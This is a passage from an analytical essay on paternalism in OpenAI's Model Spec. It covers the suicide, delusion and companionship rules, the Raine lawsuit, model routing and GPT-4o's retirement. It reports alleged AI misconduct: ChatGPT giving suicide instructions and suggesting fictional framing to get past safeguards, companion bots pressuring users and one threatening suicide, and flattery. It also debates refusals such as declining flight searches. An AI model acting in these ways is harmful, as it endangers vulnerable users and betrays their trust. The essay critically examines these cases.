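OpenAI's stated reason for shelving the feature falls somewhere in between. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company pointed to the lack of hard data on how intimate chats affect users and society. Cuban had made a similar point about young adults, saying that nobody yet knows how addictive chatbots can be. Without that knowledge, no adult's choice to use the feature could be well informed in one sense, but adults may join a drug trial if the doctors tell them which risks are unknown. Feinberg's soft paternalist would ask OpenAI to be equally open about the unknown risks and then let people decide. Jenny Kim, a lawyer who accused OpenAI of using people as guinea pigs, might reply that a drug trial also has doctors watching the patients and a plan for stopping.

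Much also depends on whether the feature would offer stories or role-play. A romance novel is the same for every reader and keeps no record of them. Schwartz points out that ChatGPT responds to a user's emotions and can tailor a fantasy as it goes along, which weakens the comparison with novels and films. OpenAI's word "smut" suggests stories, while the forum proposal is for role-play with a persona. The advisers' fear of dependence applies mainly to role-play, so OpenAI could have avoided much of that objection by offering adults explicit short stories and holding back the erotic companion.

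### Who stood to gain

Critics also suspected that OpenAI was after money. Two months before the announcement, Altman told an interviewer he was proud the company had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him saying that such short-term moves could "juice growth or revenue" but be badly misaligned with the company's long-term goal. Yet he reportedly suggested that erotica would increase both growth and revenue. He may have been consistent, since a talking avatar designed to attract users is different from a story someone asks for, but the reported remark is hard to reconcile with his assurance about "usage-maxxing".

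OpenAI's profit motive matters here because the company would be judging whether nightly use is good for a user while earning money from it. A profit motive does not make a product harmful, and publishers of romance novels have one too, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o gives outsiders some reason to doubt its judgment.

Commercial pressure helped to stop the feature. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", as The Next Web quotes the Financial Times. That same week, OpenAI told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. Dropping the feature therefore served to protect both users and the company. The research OpenAI promised could help to separate these two reasons. If it found little harm to adults, and the age checks worked, it would be hard to justify a continued refusal as concern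 for anyone's welfare.

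## Suicide and delusion: where a stated wish is overridden

In his September 2025 post, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask for it, then gave "a much more difficult example". He wrote that the model should not, by default, give instructions for suicide, but that it should help an adult who wants help with a fictional story that depicts a suicide.

OpenAI requires the model to keep refusing to help with suicide however often the user repeats the request, whereas with the angry email the model warns the user and then does as they ask. OpenAI has banned its models from enabling self-harm since the first draft of the Model Spec. In October 2025 it extended the same section to cover delusions and mania, so the model may have to refuse even an ordinary request such as a flight search.

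### A story and a set of instructions

Both requests are about suicide, but OpenAI allows one and forbids the other. They differ in what someone could do with the answer. A short story can convey a character's despair and the grief of the people left behind without including instructions a reader could follow.

Fiction about suicide carries some risk too. In Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), the hero kills himself, and Leipzig banned the novel because it feared readers would imitate him. Researchers call imitation of publicized suicides the Werther effect. OpenAI lets adults take that risk, as publishers do, and is stricter with teenagers.

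Altman's phrase "by default" is misleading because the ban on enabling self-harm was a root-level rule in October 2025, not a default. He was probably using the phrase in its everyday sense.

Users who present a request for instructions as a story are harder to deal with. If a fictional doctor explains a procedure accurately enough to follow, the fictional setting doesn't make the explanation safer. The model therefore has to judge the content of its answer, not how the user labels the request. OpenAI took this approach to restricted and sensitive content in October 2025, when it ruled out exceptions for good causes, even for research that seems legitimate. Novelists lose little under such a rule, because few scenes depend on technical accuracy.

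### What the model must do besides decline

In the version of 27 October 2025, the section is headed "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania". The model must not encourage or enable self-harm. It should tell users that they are not alone and that people can help, and it must advise anyone in imminent danger to seek help immediately. In the United States, it can direct users to 988, the national crisis line.

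The rule also applies to users who have not mentioned suicide, if the context strongly suggests a credible risk to their life. In OpenAI's example, a user writes that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy an everyday item that could be used for self-harm. The model should express concern and suggest a crisis line. It breaks the rule if it offers sympathy and then names some shops. Under the assumption of good intent, which governs the tobacco plan, the model would just name the shops.

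OpenAI gives most of its advice on tone in a separate section about mental health. The model should acknowledge the user's feelings without judging them, and should not offer a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give unrealistic reassurance. It should never change the subject or end the conversation, so a bare refusal would not be enough. When a user says they might kill themselves, OpenAI counts three replies as violations: one that opens by saying the model is not a therapist and gives a phone number, one that says there is much to live for, and one that suggests another topic.

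That section has only user-level authority, so an adult can apparently change some of it. Someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years and already has a therapist might reasonably ask ChatGPT to be blunter and to stop repeating the hotline number. The model could usually comply. But if the person were in imminent danger, it would still have to urge them to get help, because that instruction comes from the root-level section.

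OpenAI also limits what the model may do to protect people. In a related example, a user is frightened by someone loitering outside their home. The model should tell them to call the emergency services but should not contact the police itself. OpenAI allows itself more discretion than it gives the model. Altman wrote in September 2025 that automated systems might pass threats to someone's life to human reviewers. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

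### Delusions and mania

When a user has an unfounded belief that might lead to distress, OpenAI wants the model to respond to the user's feelings without endorsing the belief. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who summarized this as acknowledging feelings without reinforcing "harmful or ungrounded beliefs".

OpenAI's examples distinguish between users who seem distressed and users who don't. One user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The model should say that minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences, and ask whether there were times when the newscasters did not mention what the user was thinking. Another user says the same thing, adds that it is becoming stressful, and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them. The model must not supply reasons. It should say that people under stress can have such experiences, suggest talking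 to a clinician or someone they trust, and mention a crisis line. For this user, OpenAI regards the gentle questions from the first example as a minor failure, because they ignore the signs of distress.

OpenAI had good reason to be firmer here than it was with the flat-Earther in its 2024 draft. A flat-Earther loses little if ChatGPT doesn't argue, while someone who thinks the television is watching them may stop sleeping or confront a stranger. But the line between delusion and ordinary belief is blurred. Many people believe that God speaks to them or that a dead parent sends them signs, and some find this frightening, so a model that treated every such belief as a symptom would insult a great many people.

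The mania example is a harder test of the user's authority over their own life. A user who hasn't slept for two nights feels incredible and senses that universal truths are within reach. They ask for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow so that they can see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". The model should decline to list flights, point out that the user hasn't slept and may be acting impulsively, and suggest resting and talking to a professional or a loved one.

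Flying to Iceland is legal and harms nobody else. If the user had written only that they wanted to see the Northern Lights tomorrow, the model would have searched for flights. OpenAI overrides the request because two other sentences from the user suggest they are not thinking clearly. This is soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense, because the model delays a choice the user may not be competent to make. The user can still book the flight without the model within minutes.

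Two sentences are weak evidence, though, and could have come from a nurse who has just worked several night shifts and likes mystical language. Mill's bridge example suggests limiting the harm from such mistakes by stopping the person only long enough to check. The model could ask how the user has been feeling and whether anyone knows about the trip, then search for flights if the answers are reassuring. OpenAI's example ends after the first reply, so it doesn't show how long the model should hold off on searching.

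### How the wording changed

In its May 2024 draft, OpenAI (2024) put the ban on self-harm under "Don't provide information hazards", in the same short section as the ban on helping make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the example, the model apologized, declined, and began to suggest help for someone going through a difficult time. OpenAI referred readers to its default behaviors for similar situations.

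By February 2025 OpenAI had moved the ban to a group of rules about risky situations and spelled out the supportive part of the answer. OpenAI (2025) said that some categories of request require "refusal or extra caution". The October 2025 version replaced "extra caution" with "safe completion", OpenAI's term for giving as much help as safety allows instead of simply refusing. It also added the passages on indirect signs of risk, delusions and mania.

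Between the 2024 draft and October 2025, OpenAI kept the sentence saying the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" but expanded everything around it. OpenAI's main concern shifted from dangerous information about suicide to the person in trouble.

The October 2025 wording predates the reorganization of October 2026, but there is no general sign that the new version retreats from it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI describes harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. However, Mowshowitz noticed that the purpose of root-level rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm, which may matter here because self-harm is physical harm.

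### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, they allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions, romanticized suicide and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not intervene.

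The distinction between fiction and instructions matters here. The New York Times reported that Adam got around some of the safeguards by saying he was writing a story, an idea ChatGPT had given him.

The Raines also blame the Model Spec, in which OpenAI told its models to refuse requests about suicide, but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users to clarify their intent. The Raines argue that this made the task impossible, because a model could not find out which requests were really about suicide.

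In October 2025, OpenAI kept the instruction about questions in a section on illicit behavior, where it says the model must never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This makes sense in OpenAI's example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, because an honest person would resent the question and a dishonest one would lie. It makes much less sense for someone who may be suicidal. Crisis counselors are trained to ask callers directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and many callers tell them. OpenAI's instruction does not forbid asking out of concern, but a model could easily learn to avoid both kinds of question. The passage on indirect signs of risk, which OpenAI added two months after the Raines sued, partly addresses their criticism.

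In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to add the allegation that OpenAI had twice weakened its protections to keep people engaged. They said it told the model in 2024 to stay in conversations about self-harm instead of ending them, and in February 2025 moved suicide from its category of prohibited content to situations that call for care.

The published versions confirm that OpenAI moved the rule, and the instruction never to quit was still there in October 2025. They do not show why OpenAI made the changes, or that it relaxed the ban, which kept the same key sentence and the highest level of authority. Staying in the conversation can be humane, since a person in despair may take it badly if ChatGPT cuts them off. But staying also gives the model more chances to fail. OpenAI acknowledged in its August post that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows,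 and Adam's conversations were very long.

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards.

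The argument about terms of use resembles OpenAI's treatment of the shoplifter who poses as a shop owner, where it blames the human for the deception. That reasoning is fair when a liar sets out to harm someone else, but much weaker when the liar is the person in danger. A safeguard against suicide exists to protect people from what they ask for while in crisis, including people determined to get past it. The hundred referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, though if the Raines are right about the rest, ChatGPT urged Adam to get help and undermined that advice in the same months.

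By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whose account of Adam's death was right. Adam was a minor, so his case is of little help in deciding how far OpenAI should defer to adults. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, and the six about adults are more relevant. Some of the suits concern users who died by suicide, and others users who say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions.

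### How many people, and how well the models respond

On the day it extended the self-harm section, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives its first estimates of how many users the section might concern and reports several tests of an updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model.

| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm |
|---|---|---|
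| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Drop in failing answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% |
| Drop in undesired answers as graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% |
| Passing answers on automated tests, previous and updated GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% |

The 0.15 percent figure covers users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The Decoder applied the percentages to about 800 million weekly users and estimated that about 560,000 people a week might show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million might show signs of suicidal planning.

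These numbers do not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. At this scale, though, small differences in the model's behavior affect many people. If it responded well to 99% of those 1.2 million people, it would still fail 12,000 every week.

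OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in method can alter the estimated totals considerably, and later figures may not be comparable.

The table exaggerates the improvement, because part of the rise from 27 to 92 percent comes from how OpenAI chose the test cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new mental-health tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, so those models were likely to score low. OpenAI rightly says that, because the cases are so demanding, the failure rates do not represent ordinary use.

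Clinicians found a more modest improvement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to serious mental-health situations. In the hard conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, they found 39 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o had given, so about three in five of the failures remained. Any two reviewers agreed on 71 to 77 percent of answers. If each had marked half the answers as undesirable at random, they would have agreed on 50 percent, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

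When a company overrides a user for the user's own good, it usually appeals to experts who know better. Here the experts agree that a model should not help with suicide or reinforce a delusion, but they disagree about what it should say instead. OpenAI's own examples also differ. In the Spec, the model tells the distressed user only that it can't say why newscasters would single them out. In the October post, the model flatly tells a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts that this is impossible.

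All of these tests measure whether answers match the behavior OpenAI wants, not whether users were safer a month later. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* covers independent research in which ChatGPT still reinforced delusional beliefs. That is compatible with OpenAI's figures, since a model can fail less often than its predecessor and still make serious mistakes.

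### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

As well as relying on how each model behaves, OpenAI began in September 2025 to use a router, software that chooses which model answers each message, to send sensitive parts of conversations to models that handled them better. At first these were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had improved GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, enough to take over from them.

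Some users were furious. Paying subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, many of them for its warmth, found another model answering when they wrote about their feelings. OpenAI had not consulted them, and ChatGPT told them which model was active only if they asked. Several complained that the company was treating them like children.

Their complaint is fair by Dworkin's definition, because OpenAI changed what they had chosen, without their consent, thinking the change was better for them. It also did so quietly, like the model that secretly softens an email. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to further transparency when it significantly changes its models' behavior. The router is not part of a model's behavior, so the commitment may not strictly apply, but a user switched from one model to another would hardly notice the distinction.

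In OpenAI's defense, the switch is mild. The user still gets an answer, often a better one, and the router works message by message, so the user could be back with GPT-4o once the conversation moved on. A soft paternalist could accept an intervention this brief.

Signs of psychosis or mania are so rare that even an excellent detector will mostly flag healthy adults, whom the router then disturbs for no reason. OpenAI alludes to the arithmetic in a footnote. A detector that correctly identified 99 percent of users with such signs, and correctly cleared 99 percent of everyone else, would catch 693 of the 700 users in a million who show them. It would also flag 9,993 of the other 999,300, so about 94 percent of the people it flagged would be healthy. OpenAI's real error rates are not public.

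That error rate may be acceptable for changing models, though it would be intolerable for calling an ambulance. This is a good reason to match the strength of an intervention to the strength of the evidence, and to tell users when it happens. A short notice that another model had answered would have addressed much of the complaint. It might also have made some people in distress feel watched and say less, though users who discovered the switch on their own felt watched anyway.

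The original dispute is moot because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the question of notifying users still applies to any model they choose.

Other protections ask for consent in advance. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a way for users to name a trusted emergency contact. An adult who is well could agree to let ChatGPT alert a sister or a friend if they later seem to be in danger. They might object when the alert goes out, but they would have agreed to it knowing what it was for, so OpenAI could claim their consent with much more confidence than when it reroutes someone it hasn't asked. The scheme would protect only people who sign up, and those most at risk may have nobody they want to name.

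### A competent adult with a settled wish

The usual defense of the suicide rule is that people in a suicidal crisis are not choosing freely, because depression distorts how they see the future, and that the crisis often passes. "Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm" (Owens et al., 2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves. Up to 2 percent had died by suicide after one year, and more than 5 percent after nine years. Those rates are far higher than the general population's, but the great majority had not died by suicide. A refusal can therefore matter even though the information exists elsewhere, because delay and inconvenience give the crisis a chance to pass.

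For most of the people it affects, the rule is the most convincing kind of soft paternalism. A defender of informed preferences can accept it too, since those people would probably want something different after recovering.

Not everyone who wants to die is in such a crisis. Oregon has allowed assisted dying since 1997. An adult whom doctors expect to die within six months may ask for help to end their life, and two doctors must confirm the diagnosis and that the patient is able to make the decision and is acting voluntarily. If either doctor suspects that a psychological disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, they must refer the patient for counseling. The law closely resembles Feinberg's test. Feinberg thought that a person's authority over their own life included choosing death, and that the choice had to meet a high standard of voluntariness because it is irreversible.

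Suppose a retired teacher in Oregon with terminal cancer has thought about assisted dying for a year and discussed it with her children. She asks ChatGPT how the law works and how to raise the subject with her doctor. Nothing in the October 2025 Spec prevents a good answer. OpenAI wants models to give people legal and medical information, and it lists the legality of euthanasia as a moral question on which a model should describe the laws and the range of views without taking a side.

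A model trained to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent may still respond to a dying woman's question about assisted dying law with a crisis line and an assurance that she is not alone. She would have good reason to find that patronizing. The self-harm section has no example about assisted dying to teach the model to distinguish such a question from a sign of suicidal intent.

If she instead asks for instructions so that she can act without a doctor, the model must refuse. The section makes no exception for a competent adult, a terminal illness or a place where assisted dying is legal. This can look like hard paternalism, because her judgment is sound and OpenAI overrides it.

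OpenAI can reply that it has no way of knowing her judgment is sound. Oregon does not rely on a patient's word for this, but a chatbot has nothing else to go on, and a depressed man of thirty could send the same message. Refusing her by mistake means she has to go through her doctor, as the law expects, while he may die of an illness from which he would have recovered if the model makes the mistake of acting on his message. When the errors are so unequal, a rule without exceptions can be right even if most people who send such messages are telling the truth.

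This reply is strong in Oregon, where she has somewhere else to go. It is weaker for a man with a painful, incurable disease in a country that forbids assisted dying. He may be just as clearheaded, and the refusal may leave him with no safe way to carry out his decision. The soft paternalist can only tell him that refusing him saves the lives of people who cannot be told apart from him, which is a serious reason but not one based on his own good.

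The defense also depends on OpenAI not knowing whether the teacher is competent, and OpenAI could learn more about that. It already contemplates asking adults for identity documents to prove their age. If it could one day check a certificate from two doctors that she was competent and eligible, it could no longer refuse on the ground that her judgment might be impaired. OpenAI might still refuse because assisting a suicide outside the medical procedure is a crime in many places, or because a chatbot is a poor substitute for a doctor at a deathbed. If its only reason were that she would be better off alive, it would be overruling a competent adult about her own life.

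## Attachment to a chatbot: the rule on real-world ties

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that limits how far the model may go along with a user's requests for affection, and users cannot lift that limit. It would apply, for example, to a translator who works from home, talks to ChatGPT every evening, and one night writes, "You're the best company I have. Be more affectionate with me, and tell me you missed me today." She knows it is software, sleeps well, and sees two old friends about once a month. She is not in crisis, and nothing she wants is illegal or dangerous.

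### The rule and its examples

The section "Respect real-world ties" has root-level authority. In it, OpenAI tells the model to support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the model as a companion. The model may not take part in any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful contact with other people. It also may not initiate greater emotional closeness, for instance by flirting first.

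In one example, a user says they feel a little lonely. The model should sympathize and offer to talk about it or about something else. It breaks the rule if it says it wishes it could hold the user and calls them special. In another example, a user is developing romantic feelings for the model and asks whether that is okay. The model should say yes, so long as the feelings don't affect the user's real-life relationships or make them withdraw from "what really matters in life". It must not claim to feel a special connection too, or to see the user as other people never could.

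OpenAI's rule also covers advice about the people in a user's life. If a user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand them, the model should say a short break can be fine, warn that talking to nobody may leave them lonelier, and suggest telling the friends how they feel. It must not encourage the user to rely on the chatbot instead. The rule also repeats the August 2025 guidance on breakups, now at root level, so the model apparently still can't give a verdict on whether to break up, even if the user insists.

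These examples leave a lot of room for companionship. The model doesn't tell the lonely user to phone a friend or the user with romantic feelings to find a human partner. The translator could also get much of what she asks for. OpenAI forbids the model to escalate "proactively", but she has asked for affection. The model would be lying if it said it had missed her, but truthfulness is a user-level default, so she can lift it by asking for a role-play. The model could not tell her that it understands her better than her friends do. If she mentioned that she had begun to cancel on them, it would have to judge from her messages alone whether the evenings with ChatGPT were the cause.

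The rule's root-level authority is surprising. OpenAI describes root rules as mostly prohibitions on behavior that could contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command, and a user's waning interest in other people fits none of these categories. Root rules also bind developers, so a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models cannot instruct them to play a jealous girlfriend who resents the user's friends.

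The section may have lost its root-level authority in the version of 29 October 2026. Its subject fits the new value of human agency, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI added "defaults" on supporting agency. Constantin reports that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection. A contented adult could switch off a default but not a root rule, so the section's level matters more to the translator than its heading.

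### Why contentment makes the rule harder to defend

The main defense of the suicide rule is that most people in a crisis are not choosing freely. This does not apply to the translator, whose wish has lasted for years and who expresses it calmly. She would probably give the same answer if asked again next spring.

The two possible mistakes are also closer in severity than they are with suicide. If a model indulges someone it should have held back from, it may help them drift away from their friends over several years, which they can often reverse. Holding back unnecessarily may deprive someone who is housebound of the best part of their day.

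OpenAI's stated worry is narrower than companionship in general. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which it posted the day it added the rule, distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that harms a user's relationships or well-being or interferes with their obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users and 0.03 percent of messages in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The share of users was the same as for suicidal planning. The translator might not be among these users, since she still sees her friends.

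OpenAI also trained its models to follow the rule. In its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, with the largest cut in conversations about emotional reliance. On difficult test conversations about reliance, automated grading passed 97 percent of the updated GPT-5's answers, compared with 50 percent for the August version. Clinicians found a smaller gain, with 42 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o gave. Like the tests on suicide, these tests don't measure whether users are better off.

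Part of the rule needs no such defense, because it protects users from the product. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed people to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship further. Some started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common this behavior is, but nobody in the study had asked for it. A ban on unprompted escalation respects such users' wishes, so even a strict opponent of paternalism could support it.

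It is harder to tell whether someone chose a relationship when it grew gradually. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began using AI for small jobs such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. She later found Anthropic's Claude personable, and in November 2025 she and a customized version of it declared their love. She told Tait that she had not set out to find a companion and that "it just kind of happened". Whether Vera would choose the relationship now that she knows what it is like matters more than whether she planned it, since plenty of marriages also begin without a plan. A soft paternalist might disagree, on the grounds that she never made a choice.

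### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a model many users were attached to. Users protested that the new model was colder, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By 12 August it was in the model menu for all of them, and he said that if OpenAI ever retired it, users would get "plenty of notice".

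According to its release notes, OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Users noticed that this was the day before Valentine's Day. That May, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3, two other older models with limited use. Of the three, the model with the most attached users had the shortest notice. The retirement did not immediately affect developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

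OpenAI's announcement of the retirement says that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2. With hundreds of millions of users, that share could still be several hundred thousand people. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so the figure also understates its popularity among those who could. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to each of them.

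OpenAI wrote that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it now wanted to focus on the models most people used. Users could also change ChatGPT's settings to adjust how warm it sounded. Three days before the retirement, however, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone "more measured and grounded", nearly the opposite of what the protesters wanted.

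In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, while others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice did much to turn private disappointment into a campaign about users' rights. That result fits Shiffrin's account of paternalism, since users objected to losing the decision as well as the model.

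The protesters argued that if OpenAI cared about what users want on reflection, it should listen to them, a large group who had reflected. They could say that their preference was unusually well considered. By February 2026 they had used GPT-4o for up to 21 months, and had had six months to compare it with its successors and change their minds. They had also paid for it and read the criticism of it. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that to find out which of two pleasures is better, one should ask people who have experienced both. By that test, the users who kept going back to GPT-4o were the right people to ask.

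Users who said that GPT-4o understood them better may still have mistaken agreement for understanding. GPT-4o received the flattering update of April 2025, and in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people considered chatbots unbiased when the chatbots agreed with them. Months of comparison would not necessarily correct the mistake. This objection does not apply to the novelist who liked GPT-4o's prose, or to someone who knew that it flattered them and enjoyed it anyway.

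Whether the retirement was paternalistic depends on OpenAI's reason. If the company dropped GPT-4o because few people used it, Dworkin's third condition is not met, and the protesters lost a product to an ordinary business decision. If it acted because it thought the protesters' attachment was bad for them, it overruled them for their own good. OpenAI cited low use. It also had a legal motive that it did not mention, because several of the lawsuits over suicide and delusion concerned GPT-4o. All three reasons may have contributed, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted.

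Respect for autonomy doesn't require a company to run a model forever. Some users asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o so that they could run it themselves. This would have given them what they wanted at little cost to the company, but OpenAI could not have applied later safety fixes to their copies. Giving users more notice before retiring the model would have been easier.

The loss also gives OpenAI a reason to discourage exclusive attachment. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on research in which some users grieved when a company updated their AI companion's personality. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar reaction. After the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users felt that their companion had become someone else, and they mourned it. In the Spec's loneliness example, the bad answer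 includes the promise that the model is "always here for you", which OpenAI cannot keep because it retires models every few months.

That is a reason to be honest with users, whether or not human friends are better than software, but honesty would be enough. People buy dogs they expect to outlive, and the translator could accept the same risk if OpenAI told her about it plainly.

### Trials of companionship

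OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial on the subject, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each to one of nine groups. The groups combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant liked). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

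By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Neither change is good evidence of a chatbot's effects, because the trial had no group that did not use one, and people's moods and social lives can change over a month anyway. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the researchers reported small differences between the groups, including an early advantage for voice that faded with heavy use. In a later version, they found no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

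In every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use beyond five minutes. Heavy use may make people lonely, as news reports often concluded, or lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. Both could be true, and loneliness and heavy use could reinforce each other in the same person.

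The participants were also unlike the translator. Researchers recruited them, and they exchanged about 11 messages per person per day, more than 300,000 in all. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion study of ordinary use by Jason Phang and colleagues, analyzed more than three million conversations. It found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and a trial of average adults can easily miss what happens to such a group.

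Unlike the larger trial, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's (2025) included a control group that did not use a chatbot. They assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their relationships. A trial of that size could have missed a small effect, but the result is evidence against the fear that a few weeks of light use will pull most people away from their friends.

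Chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a week-long study, the relief recurred from day to day. A hedonist would count each instance of relief as a real benefit. However, the other person was a stranger, who wouldn't visit during an illness or remember personal details years later, as a friend might.

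The trials most relevant to the translator vary how much a chatbot seeks a relationship. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran them with 3,532 people for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They used a steering vector, a pattern that strengthens or weakens one trait when added to a model's internal activity as it writes. This let them turn relationship-seeking up or down by fixed amounts without rewriting the model's instructions, and compare people who had talked to a colder, a friendlier or a very clingy version, some of them for a month.

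People were most attracted and attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, and stronger relationship-seeking made the model less appealing. A company that tuned its chatbot for popularity would therefore end up with a warm companion rather than an obsessive one. After a month, participants still showed signs of wanting to return to the model, but the researchers found no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health. Participants who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were also more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

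Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "wanting" something from "liking" it, since a smoker can crave a cigarette but barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues found experimental evidence that a chatbot's warmth can create a similar gap between what draws people back and what improves their lives. If so, the fact that the translator returns every night is only weak evidence that doing so is good for her.

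However, a chatbot can fail to improve well-being without doing harm. Most things people do for company or amusement, such as watching a detective series, would probably not improve their measured well-being after a month, and nobody restricts them for that reason. Averages could also hide opposite effects, if a warm chatbot helped one participant and made another lonelier. No trial has followed people for the years over which a friendship fades, and nobody can randomly assign people to fall in love with a chatbot. None of these trials compared users whose chatbot had the rule on real-world ties with users whose chatbot didn't.

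The evidence is therefore a reason to be cautious about designing chatbots to seek attachment, but a much weaker reason for OpenAI to make them refuse affection to an adult who asks for it and still has friends.

### Two readings of the rule

On one reading, OpenAI is protecting what users themselves want in the longer term. Most people want friends, and psychologists commonly define loneliness as the gap between the contact people have and the contact they want. A chatbot can ease loneliness enough that a person stops calling anyone. By the time they miss their friends, the friends may have stopped inviting them. OpenAI's word "capacity" fits this reading, because a person who loses the habits and skills of friendship loses options they may want later. Altman's worry, in his August 2025 post, about people whom ChatGPT nudges away from their longer-term well-being fits it too.

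If that were the rule's whole purpose, though, OpenAI could let users switch it off. A person who has thought about the risks and still wants the companion has no unmet longer-term preference for the rule to protect. OpenAI lets the same adult lift the rule against white lies and, after a warning, send an email that could get them fired. OpenAI could answer that a user deep in an exclusive attachment is the wrong person to judge whether it has gone too far. That may be true of some users, but OpenAI would need evidence about the translator before saying this of her.

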